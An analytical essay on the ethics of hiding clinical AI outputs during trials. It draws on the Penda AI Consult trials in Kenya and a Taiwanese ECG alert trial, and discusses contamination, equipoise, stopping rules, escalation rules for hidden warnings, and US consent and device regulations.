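A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the AI arm. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the officer's decision about the advice was justified in only 284 cases. Officers complied fully in 195 cases, so even if the panel objected to all of those, officers followed the advice only partly or not at all in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions. So the trial measured the effect of offering the alerts to officers who often set them aside. Patients might have done better if officers had followed more of the advice, but the trial can't show this.

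The panel also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI arm's notes. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that this may not have led to a measurable benefit because many primary care patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Even a real improvement in the officer's reasoning would therefore change few outcomes.

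### When the control group gets some of the treatment

Contamination happens when people in one arm of a trial receive part of what the other arm is testing. In the Penda trial, a configuration error in the record system briefly gave some control officers access to AI Consult. The researchers counted 45 affected consultations, about 1% of the control arm, which is too few to matter much.

Learning may have been a bigger problem. Many of the control officers had probably used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks in the first study, since both studies recruited about a hundred officers from the same network. If they kept the habits they had learned, their patients were already getting some of the benefit. The trial's article doesn't report how many control officers had used the tool before. Officers in the same clinic also talk to each other. In a survey at the end of the first study, one wrote that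 the improvement in notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

If control patients receive a share *k* of the tool's benefit, the trial measures only 1 − *k* of its true effect. Suppose half of the control officers retained half of the benefit, so *k* is 0.25. A tool that prevents six failures per 1,000 patients would then appear to prevent only 4.5. This contamination is also a matter of fairness, because control patients go without the tool for the sake of a comparison that it makes less accurate.

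### Did hidden ECG alerts cost lives in Taiwan?

The Penda trial doesn't settle whether control patients lost anything, but those in a Taiwanese trial apparently did. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an ECG to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial included 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in emergency and hospital care. Physicians could see the risk scores of patients in the alert arm, and a high score also triggered a text message asking them to attend to the patient closely. They treated control patients as usual, without the scores.

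Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert arm and 4.3% in the control arm had died. The hazard ratio, which compares the death rates over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99.

A copy of the trial's registry entry at Syfrah (2021) gives the sizes of the arms as 8,001 and 7,964, from which we can work out the number of deaths averted per patient covered:

0.043 − 0.036 = 0.007

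The standard error of this difference is:

√(0.036 × 0.964/8,001 + 0.043 × 0.957/7,964) ≈ 0.0031

The 95% interval is 0.007 ± 1.96 × 0.0031, or about 0.001 to 0.013. The alerts therefore averted about seven deaths per 1,000 patients covered, with a plausible range of one to 13. That is one death averted for every 143 patients, with a range from one for every 77 to one for every 1,000. At the upper end of the hazard ratio's interval, 0.99, the benefit would be even smaller, at about one death averted for every 2,400 patients.

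By the central estimate, about 56 more patients in the control arm would have survived 90 days if their physicians had seen the alerts, with a range from about eight to 104. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a news summary of the trial, concludes that the system "unambiguously saved lives". That's too strong, because the result only just reached statistical significance.

Most of the benefit was among patients with high scores, who made up about 9% of each arm. Of these patients, 23% died in the control arm and 16% in the alert arm. The researchers could make this comparison because they had scores for the control patients too. The comparison is fair because the alert could not have changed the ECG that triggered it. The same analysis would be less reliable at Penda, even with shadow mode. Officers who learn from the tool trigger fewer alerts, so the visits that still trigger one differ from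 those that trigger one in the control group.

The timing of the control patients' scores is less certain. *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives* says that the model monitored their ECGs and that physicians saw the results only after the trial. The registry entry excludes patients whose ECG was taken while the AI system was inactive, which would be unnecessary if the researchers had planned to score stored ECGs later. Both details suggest that the model scored the ECGs in real time, but the exclusion may only have kept the arms comparable. The notes to Lin and colleagues' figures describe scores for all 15,965 patients but not when the model computed them.

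The timing does not affect the estimate of deaths averted, but it determines whether nearly 700 high-risk warnings about control patients existed while somebody could still have acted on them or were generated only afterwards.

The reason for the benefit is also uncertain. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggests that patients may have done better simply because clinicians spent more time with them and ordered more tests. The causes of death lend this some support. Among the high-risk patients, the published percentages imply one or two cardiac deaths in the alert arm and about 16 in the control arm. That difference accounts for only about a third of the roughly 44 fewer deaths in the alert arm. The alert seems to have worked largely as a sign that a patient was very ill.

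If so, contamination could have biased this trial's result in the opposite direction from Penda's. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, notes that the trial randomized individual patients, so the same physician could have patients in both arms. Patients whose alerts were visible received more intensive care. If beds or the physician's time were short, some of that care may have been diverted from equally sick control patients. The trial would then overstate how many lives the alerts would save if every patient had them, and the control patients would have been worse off than if there had been no trial. Assigning whole wards or hospitals to one arm would reduce this risk but require more patients.

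### The argument from equipoise

The usual defence of withholding outputs is equipoise, meaning that experts don't know whether patients do better with the tool. If that is true, control patients are not denied anything known to help them. Giving the tool to everyone would also be an experiment, but a less informative one without a comparison group. Papareddy and colleagues describe this problem with TREWS, the sepsis warning system. Patients were treated sooner if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but there was no group without TREWS. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster on better-staffed wards or for patients who were more obviously ill.

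Before the Taiwanese trial, it was uncertain whether ECG alerts would save lives. A model that predicts death accurately may not prevent any deaths, because physicians may already know which patients are dying or have nothing more to offer them. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports another randomized trial of an ECG model, one that looks for hearts that pump weakly. It found no significant difference in deaths, with 4.5% in the control group and 4.3% in the AI group. The assumption that ECG alerts save lives was therefore correct for the model in the Taiwanese trial but unsupported for this one.

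Penda's case is harder because its managers had already formed an opinion. During the first study, they reviewed the red alerts, found them generally good and coached officers to act on them, while hiding the same kind of alerts from the other half of the staff. It would be odd for them to coach some officers to act on red alerts and then claim not to know whether the others would benefit from seeing them.

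But good alerts don't guarantee that patients will do better, because officers may ignore them and responding to them takes time. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with access and 13.0 without, and in a busy clinic longer visits leave less time for other patients. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both arms. The effect on outcomes was therefore still uncertain when the trial began. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), the sponsor's summary of the protocol, describes the tool's safety and benefit to patients as open questions. The result supports that view, since the trial could not establish a benefit even though the panel approved of nine in ten red alerts.

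I don't think uncertainty about a tool extends to each of its warnings, which weakens this defence. Experts can be unsure whether AI Consult improves care on average and still agree that a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart needs a proper examination. Penda also set the tool to show red when an officer had not recorded a patient's vital signs, and we don't need a randomized trial to know that vital signs matter.

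Researchers could sort the alerts before the trial starts. Clinicians in both arms would see the few kinds that any competent clinician would act on, such as missing vital signs or a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy, and only those in the intervention arm would see the rest. The measured effect would be smaller, because control patients would get some of the benefit. But it would be more useful, because it would show what the AI adds to basic safety checks that a clinic ought to have anyway. Researchers would still have to decide what to do when a single alert outside the agreed kinds points to a danger that nobody had foreseen.

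### When should a trial stop?

Equipoise can disappear while a trial is running. An efficacy stopping rule sets in advance how strong the evidence of benefit must be to end the trial early, so that control patients no longer go without the tool. The rule has to be strict because if researchers check the data five times and stop as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, a useless tool will appear to make a difference about 14% of the time. One common rule, with a single check halfway through the trial, requires a *p* of about 0.005 to stop then.

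Such a rule would probably not have helped the control patients in Taiwan. If the hazard ratio had been 0.83 halfway through, *p* would have been about 0.14, and the trial would have continued. It would have stopped only if the alerts had reduced the death rate by about 30% instead of 17%. A rule like this protects control patients from missing out on a very large benefit, but a moderate benefit only becomes clear near the end of the trial.

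The Penda trial had a safety monitoring board but no rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective. Agweyu and colleagues say this was because the tool advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. That is a weak reason, since advice can save lives, as the Taiwanese alerts apparently did. But the omission had little practical effect. The trial enrolled all its patients in 12 weeks, and even its final result (*p* = 0.13) would not have met an ordinary stopping rule.

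A trial can also be unfair if it is too small to answer its question, because control patients still go without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial on the optimistic assumption that the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. By the usual formula, with the trial's own allowance for the grouping of patients by officer, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to reliably detect the reduction they actually estimated. About 20,000 of these patients would go without the tool, and if the estimate is right, about 90 of them would have a treatment failure that the tool could have prevented.

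The researchers estimated that measuring an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer, would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided against extending the trial. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works at PATH, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He is nevertheless working to bring the tool to health systems around the world, which may well be reasonable for a tool that costs four cents per patient and has shown no sign of causing harm. But if the current evidence is enough for a worldwide rollout, it would be hard to justify withholding the tool from tens of thousands of people in another trial.

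### Sharing the wait

Withholding outputs is easier to justify in a staggered rollout, where every clinic eventually gets the tool and chance decides the order. This is fairest when a health service could not start everywhere at once anyway. Penda could partly argue this, because it had to train and coach its officers, and the tool became very slow when many of them used it at the same time. An ethics committee accepted that the first study did not change the care patients would have received during the rollout, which was one reason the committee required no separate consent.

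A staggered rollout may leave as many patients without the tool as an ordinary trial with two equal arms. If clinics join at equal intervals, about half of all visits take place without it. Visits with the tool also tend to come later in the study, so a change in the weather or an outbreak of flu can look like an effect of the AI.

To have fewer patients go without the tool, researchers can assign two patients to it for every one in the control arm. For the same precision, the trial needs about 12.5% more patients in total than one with equal arms, but its control arm is a quarter smaller.

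Another option is to use the tool for every patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study at two clinics in Nigeria in which health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from an LLM. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. But each patient can receive only one course of treatment, so the study can show whether the plan improved but not whether the patient did better as a result.

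Delayed access, in which the control group gets the tool after the trial, helps most when people will still need it then. A Penda officer who had to wait three months can use the tool for years, and a patient with diabetes will probably be back. It does very little for someone who comes to an emergency department once. Merschel reports that 14 military hospitals in Taiwan now use the ECG system. This helps future patients, possibly including some from the control arm, but not those who died during the trial.

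## What should happen when a hidden output says a patient is in danger?

In Penda's first study, the log contained several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain. The officer treating the patient could not see them, and the patient died. Showing that the trial was fair to its comparison group would not settle what anyone owed this patient.

What researchers owe the patient depends on what they knew and when. Nobody may have been reading the log, a researcher may have read the warning while there was still time to act, or a researcher may have found months later that the model had detected a disease the doctors missed.

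### When nobody is reading the log

A team that leaves its log unread doesn't know which patients are in danger, so it hasn't ignored any particular patient, but it did decide earlier not to look. Ethicists have argued about that choice mostly when discussing incidental findings, which are discoveries that matter to a participant's health but lie outside the aims of the study, such as a tumour on a brain scan taken for memory research. *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies* (Nix, 2026) puts their frequency at about 3% of brain scans of apparently healthy volunteers.

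One side of the argument starts from the duty of easy rescue. In Peter Singer's example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes matter little compared with a life. Koplin and colleagues, whose position Nix criticizes, conclude that researchers should look for serious findings as well as report the ones they notice. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* makes a similar case for genetic data. It contrasts this view with one based on ancillary care, the medical help that researchers owe participants beyond what the study requires. Most people who take the ancillary care view think that researchers must disclose findings they happen to notice but need not look for them.

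An AI's log doesn't fit either position well. Searching genetic data means running extra analyses, but in a silent trial the model has already done the analysis and somebody only has to read the result. That makes "we never looked" a weaker excuse than it would be for a genetics laboratory. The warning also isn't incidental, because the study is meant to test whether such warnings are right.

Some teams rule out disclosure altogether. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a tool in shadow mode on 13,802 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners in Greater Manchester. The study design excluded acting on any individual result, and the team anonymised the data before analysing them, so nobody could then disclose a finding to the patient concerned.

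This is easier to defend than it sounds, because hospital staff were going to read every X-ray anyway and the tool was meant to set the order. For most patients with lung cancer, a hidden flag probably meant a longer wait for the report. It would have mattered more to a patient whose cancer the AI detected and the human reader missed. The study can't show how often that happened, because the team estimated the tool's sensitivity from 1,282 cancers whose X-ray reports had already described an abnormality.

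An unread log is much harder to justify if no one else is about to examine the patient. Before choosing one, a team should at least estimate how many correct warnings would go unread.

### When a researcher reads the warning in time

Suppose an engineer checking the log sees a sepsis warning about a patient on a ward upstairs, and nobody has ordered antibiotics. It seems the engineer could easily save the patient by alerting the ward.

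Nix argues that the duty of easy rescue rarely applies even to brain scans. He thinks it applies only if acting is virtually certain to help the other person and to place little burden on either of them. He cites a study by Gibson and colleagues of 1,000 scans, 21 of which showed a potentially serious lesion. Radiographers, the staff who take the scans, flagged 66 and were right about five. Radiologists found all 21 but also raised 158 false alarms. Even a correct finding may not help the patient. In another study, 93 of 98 patients with a type of brain cyst that caused no symptoms had not needed surgery after ten years.

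The radiographers' specificity was 94%. Nix gives it as 6%, but that is roughly the share of scans without a serious lesion that the radiographers wrongly flagged. Most of their flags were wrong because serious lesions are rare, and any model that looks for a rare danger has the same problem.

Nix's conditions are too strict as a test of whether to do anything at all. Someone who hears shouting from a pond should walk over and look, even if they think it is probably children playing. It takes little effort for the engineer to ask a clinician to open the record or phone the ward, and nobody has to tell the patient about the output. The false alarms Nix describes cause anxiety, needless tests and trouble with insurance for volunteers who have been living at home without symptoms, which are much greater burdens than a call to a nurse.

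Researchers may also owe participants more than a passer-by would. *A Just Standard* describes Henry Richardson and Leah Belsky's view that participants entrust part of their health to researchers when they let them collect confidential information or take samples. On this view, how much researchers owe depends on how much access participants gave them. *Ethical framework for the detection, management and communication of incidental findings* concludes that researchers have a stronger duty to rescue participants than ordinary citizens have to rescue each other. International guidance has moved in this direction. According to *A chronological discourse analysis of ancillary care provision in guidance documents*, the 2021 CIOMS guidelines were the first to clearly recognize ancillary care as an obligation.

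However, entrustment begins with consent, and researchers in many silent trials don't ask for it. It would be odd if they owed patients less because they hadn't asked. Access to patients' records seems a better basis for the duty, because it lets researchers see a warning that the treating clinician can't.

The classic cases of ancillary care also differ from a silent trial in what the patient needs. *Providing Ancillary Care in Clinical Research* discusses a participant who turned out to have lymphoma during a malaria vaccine trial in Equatorial Guinea, where specialist treatment was hard to get. A hospital patient in a silent trial already has doctors and nurses, so the researcher only has to make sure they know about the warning.

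There are serious objections to passing on a hidden warning. The model may be broken, like the one in Toronto that Kwong and colleagues tested. Passing on every warning there would have alarmed many families for nothing. Each disclosure also affects the study's data. And the patient is still receiving ordinary care, so the staff may already have spotted the problem. That last objection is often correct, but a clinician can check it in a few minutes, so it is a reason to open the record rather than to keep quiet.

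So the engineer has a duty to the patient to have someone with clinical training check the record promptly, and to make sure the ward is called if the record doesn't show that staff are already dealing with the problem. It is less clear whether a team could do this for every warning.

### How many of the warnings would be right?

Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 10,000 patients over a year, and 1% of them are in danger.

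True warnings: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 80

False warnings: 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 990

Share of warnings that are right: 80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%

A researcher who passed on every warning would make about three calls a day and be right once every four or five days. The calls do more good than harm if the benefit of a true warning is more than about 12.4 times (990/80) the harm of a false one. The benefit easily exceeds that if a call leads a nurse to take someone's blood pressure, but it may not if the call leads to a biopsy.

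The team could raise the warning threshold, which we assume lowers the sensitivity to 50% and raises the specificity to 99%. Or a physician could read all 1,070 warnings alongside the patients' records before anyone calls the ward. In the table, this physician recognizes 90% of the true warnings and dismisses 90% of the false ones.

| What the team passes on | True warnings | False warnings | Share right | Benefit needed, as a multiple of harm |
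|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 12.4 |
| Only those above a higher threshold | 50 | 99 | 34% | 2.0 |
| Only those a physician confirms | 72 | 99 | 42% | 1.4 |

Raising the threshold or having a physician review the warnings makes disclosure much easier to justify. The higher threshold withholds 30 correct warnings, while the physician withholds only eight. However, the physician has to read every warning, which takes 89 hours a year at five minutes each.

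The case is weaker still if staff are already treating 60 of the 80 patients, because they would then learn something they needed to know from only 20 of the 1,070 warnings. A physician can leave out the other 60 by reading the record, but a threshold can't separate them from the 20.

The Manchester figures are close to the invented ones. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of the X-rays showed a detectable cancer. At the strictest of three settings, they estimated 125 true flags and 1,365 false ones, so 8.4% of the flags would be right. At the loosest setting, the tool would catch nine more cancers but raise 3,735 more false flags, and only 2.6% of all its flags would be right.

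There is also evidence that a physician can quickly screen out false alarms. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, had an AI compare 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' reports. It flagged 5,289 for possible omissions. A radiologist employed by the software company reviewed them in less than five hours, about three seconds each, and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of those as clinically relevant. The check raised the share of flags confirmed as relevant from 0.7% to 74%. Nobody rechecked the 5,242 discarded cases, so they may include real omissions.

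A warning about a chest X-ray is unusually quick to check because the physician can look at the spot the AI marked. A sepsis score is harder to check because the model may have combined 50 measurements, none of them alarming alone. A physician who finds nothing wrong in the record therefore can't be sure the warning was false. Someone who can see the patient can judge better, which is another reason to phone the ward when in doubt.

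### When a researcher finds a missed diagnosis months later

A finding discovered late is often easier to verify, because the researcher may have a scan that another expert can review, and perhaps later scans that show what happened.

The Alfred Hospital in Melbourne handled such findings well. In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022) ran a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull on 2,916 earlier head scans, looking for bleeds that the original reports had missed. A neuroradiologist reviewed the 20 scans that the tool flagged. Ten flags were false and one was unclear. The other nine scans showed blood, but in five of them it was either already in a separate report or a normal result of surgery.

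A neuroradiologist reviewed 20 scans and confirmed four missed bleeds. The team told the emergency department and corrected the reports. Two of the patients had since had another scan, which showed that the blood had gone. The emergency department arranged contact with the other two, and neither had suffered lasting harm.

The arguments against disclosure were weak in this case. An expert had confirmed the findings, telling the patients could not spoil a study of old scans, and clinicians providing ordinary care had already had a chance to catch them.

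Missed bleeds are rare, but they do happen. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports 29 bleeds that an AI found and the original reports had left out, among 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* reports eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed, among 3,902 examinations. In a lung nodule programme that Topff and colleagues cite, an AI flagged 50 of 19,246 emergency CT scans, and the reports for 34 of them were then corrected.

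Correcting a report does not ensure that the patient is told about the finding. In the Dutch study, 25 of the 35 confirmed omissions were possible lung nodules, and one patient's nodule turned out to be ovarian cancer that had spread. Topff and colleagues do not report whether anyone told the patients, and they had no data on outcomes.

Researchers' duty at this stage depends on whether the information can still help the patient. A nodule may still be treatable, but a warning that a patient would develop sepsis last March is too late to act on, and all anyone can offer is an honest explanation. The Boston raters, who thought AMIE's hidden plan was much better than the clinician's for five patients, could have asked a clinician to check whether any of the five still needed something, such as an overdue test, which would still have been worth doing after eight weeks.

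The team can act on a hidden warning only if it can trace the patient. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a review process in which early research on de-identified images must not affect anyone's care, but the ethics committee also checks how the team will handle a tumour it finds by chance. These requirements conflict once someone sees a tumour. A simple solution is for someone outside the research team to hold the key that links images to names, and to use it only for a confirmed and serious finding.

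### Four possible escalation rules

Papareddy and colleagues call for "mechanisms to safeguard patient rights" in silent trials, and an escalation rule is an obvious candidate. Few published silent trials describe one. Bramley and colleagues ruled out disclosure, and the Boston paper mentions no rule. The best counts of how often researchers use such a rule come from studies of suicidal thoughts.

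The table applies four possible rules to the 10,000 patients in the example, again at five minutes per warning.

| Rule | Warnings read in a year | Reading time | Delay | Patients whose care may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | None | Nobody ever acts | 0 |
| Monthly audit of one warning in ten | 107 | 9 hours | Up to a month | Very few |
| Disclosure above a severity threshold | 149 | 12 hours | Minutes to hours | 149 |
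| Independent clinician reads everything | 1,070 | 89 hours | Hours, or longer overnight | 171 |

**No escalation** needs no extra resources and avoids biasing the data. It suits a tool like the one in Manchester, where a person will soon examine the same image anyway.

A periodic audit is good at finding faults in the software, but it can be slow to find a patient in danger. In a study of a mental health chatbot, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, two researchers read anonymised transcripts twice a week to look for missed signs of risk and inappropriate replies. If a user wrote something alarming just after a review, the researchers might not read it for three or four days. That delay is reasonable for lung nodules, which usually grow slowly, but it makes an audit nearly useless for sepsis, which can become life-threatening within hours.

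**A severity threshold** is the usual rule in suicide studies where participants answer questions on their phones several times a day. The team decides in advance which answers will trigger a call. For *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020), Nock, Kleiman and colleagues surveyed 24 experts. Most thought that if the software cannot alert the team, someone should check the answers at least every weekday. They also agreed that the team should respond within 12 hours of learning that a participant is at imminent risk.

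The 12 hours start when somebody reads the answer, so under weekday checks an answer sent on Friday evening could wait until Monday before the 12 hours begin. Other teams respond much faster. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes automatic messages to the investigators, who contacted the participant within 15 minutes, and then the parents if the participant didn't reply.

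The panel could not agree on how to define high or imminent risk, but researchers still have to set a threshold. *Anhedonia Links Sleep Problems and Suicidal Thoughts* used a fairly demanding one for adolescents. It required a very intense wish to die, together with either strong intent or doubt about staying safe. Any report of a suicide plan or attempt also met the threshold.

*Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) describes a study that followed adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 30 days. The team phoned participants within 12 hours if they reported such thoughts at moderate or high intensity. Among the 94 people who completed the survey afterwards, the team carried out 78 risk checks with 33 participants. Eighteen of the 33 made or reviewed a safety plan, and none needed the police, a crisis team or a hospital. Another 21 people declined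 the check or never replied.

The rule made some participants less honest. Of 81 who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) admitted understating or hiding them at least once. When the researchers asked why people had considered doing so, the most common answer was that they did not want a call. The study had no group without the rule, so some participants might have held back anyway. The calls had little measurable effect. After a survey with unusually strong suicidal thoughts, the next score was 0.27 points lower with a call than without one, on a scale from 4 to 20.

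A silent trial largely avoids this problem, because patients can't hide a falling blood pressure to avoid a phone call. But nurses who know that someone will ring about the worst cases might watch patients a little less closely. The warnings also differ from those in suicide research. A participant who reports an intention to die has told the researchers something about themselves, and that deserves a response even if most such people never make an attempt. A risk score is only an estimate, and how much attention it deserves depends on how accurate the model has been.

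**An independent clinician** who reads every hidden output offers the most protection. This person should be outside both the care team and the group analysing the results, and needs access to the patient's full record. The software company's radiologist, for example, could not see patients' earlier X-rays, and three of the 12 findings that the Dutch hospitals rejected were old and unchanged.

In the example, the reading takes less than two hours a week, but having someone available at every hour takes more than four full-time people. A hospital could add the task to the work of a team that is already on call, or accept that warnings at night will wait until morning and say so in the protocol.

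This rule also biases the results, though the team can put limits on the bias. Suppose the clinician passes on the 72 true and 99 false warnings from the earlier table, and the ward prevents half of the 72 deteriorations. There are then 64 deteriorations instead of 100, and the model flagged 44 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 69% rather than 80%. But the team knows which 171 patients the calls were about. Of these, 135 stayed well, and if the team counts them all as prevented deteriorations, the sensitivity comes out at 90%. The team can therefore report that the true figure is between 69% and 90%. A larger trial or a separate review of the 135 cases could narrow this wide range.

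When nobody has tried a model on live patients, it makes sense for a clinician to read a small batch of its warnings first. If the warnings are nonsense, as in Toronto, the team has lost a few hours and alarmed no one. If many are right, the team can set a threshold for disclosure and pay for proper clinical cover.

Researchers should settle these details before the first patient enters the study, including the name of the person who makes the call. *An implementation framework for the feedback of individual research results* argues that researchers should write the plan and the ethics committee should review it. A research nurse quoted in *‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’*, a study of ancillary care in Malawi, did not want such care to be obligatory but thought a team should do exactly what its protocol promises. A written rule also protects the patient from a conflict of interest,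 because a researcher deciding on the spot has a reason to leave the data undisturbed.

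## Who must approve a study with hidden outputs, and must patients agree?

A team that wants to hide an AI's outputs during a study may need approval from an ethics committee and a medical device regulator, as well as consent from patients. The requirements depend largely on whether the project is research or quality improvement, and on whether the software counts as an investigational device when nobody giving care can see its outputs.

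### Research or quality improvement?

In the United States, federally funded or supported research on people must follow the Common Rule, and some institutions apply it more widely. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the online text of the rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Quality improvement aims to make care better in a particular place. The Common Rule requires neither ethics review nor consent for a project that is only quality improvement.

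The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives examples of quality improvement and research. Hospitals are doing quality improvement when they adopt a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then check their charts to see whether errors fell. A project that introduces an untested intervention, partly to gather scientific evidence on how well it works, may also be research. A plan to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research, because people also publish accounts of projects that are not research, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it.

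A silent trial falls between these examples. The model may be untested, but the hospital isn't introducing an intervention, because nobody acts on the output. The trial's purpose is then a better guide to whether it is research or quality improvement, since the hidden log and the patients' care could be identical in both. If a hospital buys a sepsis tool that already works elsewhere and runs it silently for a month to choose a warning threshold for its own wards, that is probably quality improvement. If the same hospital runs a company's unproven model so that the company can show other customers how accurate it is, that is research.

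The Common Rule applies only to research with human subjects, but a patient can be a subject even if the researcher has no contact with them. It is enough that the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates" identifiable private information about them. A risk score stored with a patient's record number fits that description. The HHS guidance predates this wording and quotes a definition without the word "generates", so a team that reads only the guidance could miss that generating such a score can make the patient a subject.

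Korom and colleagues describe Penda's first study as quality improvement, but they also obtained approval from a research ethics committee at AMREF Health Africa, a national research licence, and the agreement of the health ministry, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County. They treated the rollout as separate from the research. Penda chose to give the tool to half of its officers as part of its quality work, and Penda and OpenAI then studied the records. The committee accepted that the research itself did not change patients' care.

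This reasoning is sound if a clinic would have staggered the rollout anyway, but weaker if it divided its staff to create a comparison. The committee's approval number dates from 2024 and the rollout began in January 2025, so Penda had probably planned the research before it switched the tool on, which is good practice. But a committee might take the rollout as given and review only the analysis of records, even though the decision about who sees the alerts matters most to patients. A committee should therefore review the rollout and the research together.

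### When can a US committee waive consent?

Some research on patient records is exempt from most of the Common Rule. One exemption applies if researchers record the information without identifying patients, do not contact them and will not re-identify them. A team that relies on this exemption therefore cannot warn any of the patients whose records it studies.

Another exemption covers the analysis of identifiable health information that HIPAA, the federal privacy law, already regulates. This exemption does not ban contacting patients, so it leaves more room for an escalation rule. But it applies only to "information collection and analysis", and a committee may doubt that a study whose staff may phone the ward fits that description. A study exempt from the Common Rule must still meet HIPAA's own requirements for permission.

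If a study is not exempt, the committee can waive consent when it finds that all five of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to patients.
- The team could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver.
- If the team uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use information without identifiers instead.
- The waiver will not adversely affect patients' rights and welfare.
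- Patients will receive additional relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

A study poses minimal risk if the expected harm is no more likely or serious than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. When the model's output is hidden, it is hard to decide what to compare the study with. The committee should count only the risks that the research adds to those patients would face anyway.

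Suppose a warning tool would prevent five deaths per 1,000 patients, and a study hides its warnings for 2,000 patients. The tool could have saved ten of those who die. If the hospital had never used the tool, those ten would have died without the study too, so the research added no risk. If the hospital was already using the tool and switched it off for the study, the research caused the ten deaths.

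The distinction is reasonable, even though the patients are equally badly off in both cases, because a hospital has no duty to own every useful tool, but a study that takes one away makes somebody worse off. At Penda, for example, it would matter whether officers in the comparison group could still use the earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda had introduced in February 2024 and which gave advice on request.

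The comparison leaves out the fact that, once the model runs, the team holds a warning that would not exist without the study and that somebody could easily act on. The patient is no worse off than before, so the study may meet the condition about risk. The condition about rights and welfare gives the committee a better basis for asking whether the team should log the warning without acting on it.

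Researchers often argue that asking every patient for consent is impracticable. If a silent trial needs 3,000 patients and each consent conversation takes ten minutes, the conversations take 500 hours, which is a lot for a small hospital team. But the later trial at Penda shows that obtaining consent on this scale is feasible in walk-in clinics. Agweyu and colleagues report that research assistants obtained written consent for 10,591 eligible patients in 12 weeks, or about eight per clinic per day. The argument for a waiver is much stronger for patients who arrive unconscious, or for a model that scores everyone on a ward every few minutes.

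Teams can easily forget the last condition because it applies after the study. After a silent trial, a hospital could tell patients that it tested a model on their records, how accurate the model was and whether the hospital plans to use it. Telling them cannot affect the results because the study is over.

### Is a model that nobody sees an investigational device?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for studies of medical devices, and these apply whether or not the government pays for the study. Software can be a device, although US law excludes some decision-support software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations.

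eCFR's *Applicability* gives the scope of the device-study rules, which cover clinical investigations of a device's safety and effectiveness. Hiding the output does not by itself take a study outside them, because measuring how well a model detects disease is a way of studying its effectiveness. It does make the study less risky, and the rules are lighter for lower risks.

For a device that poses a significant risk, the sponsor generally needs FDA approval before starting. For other devices, the sponsor can instead seek approval from an ethics committee, briefly explaining why the risk is not significant. The sponsor must also label the device, monitor the study, keep records, refrain from promoting the device and ensure investigators obtain consent unless an exception applies.

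Certain studies of diagnostic devices are exempt from nearly all of this. Under 21 CFR 812.2(c)(3), the sponsor must meet the relevant labelling requirements, and the testing must satisfy four conditions:

- It is noninvasive.
- It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk.
- It does not by design or intention introduce energy into the patient.
- Nobody uses it to make a diagnosis without confirmation by another, medically established product or procedure.

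A silent model that reads existing scans easily meets the first three conditions, and it meets the fourth because nobody uses its output to make a diagnosis. A study with an escalation rule can still meet the fourth if a clinician checks the record and the ward then examines the patient in the usual way, because established methods then confirm or reject the warning. A rule requiring staff to start treatment based on the score alone would be harder to reconcile with the exemption.

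The exemption less clearly covers models that do something other than diagnose. A hidden management plan recommends treatment, so the model that produces it may not be a diagnostic device. A length-of-stay model, which predicts when a bed will be free, may not be a medical device at all. A team that is unsure can ask the FDA or follow the lighter rules for devices without significant risk.

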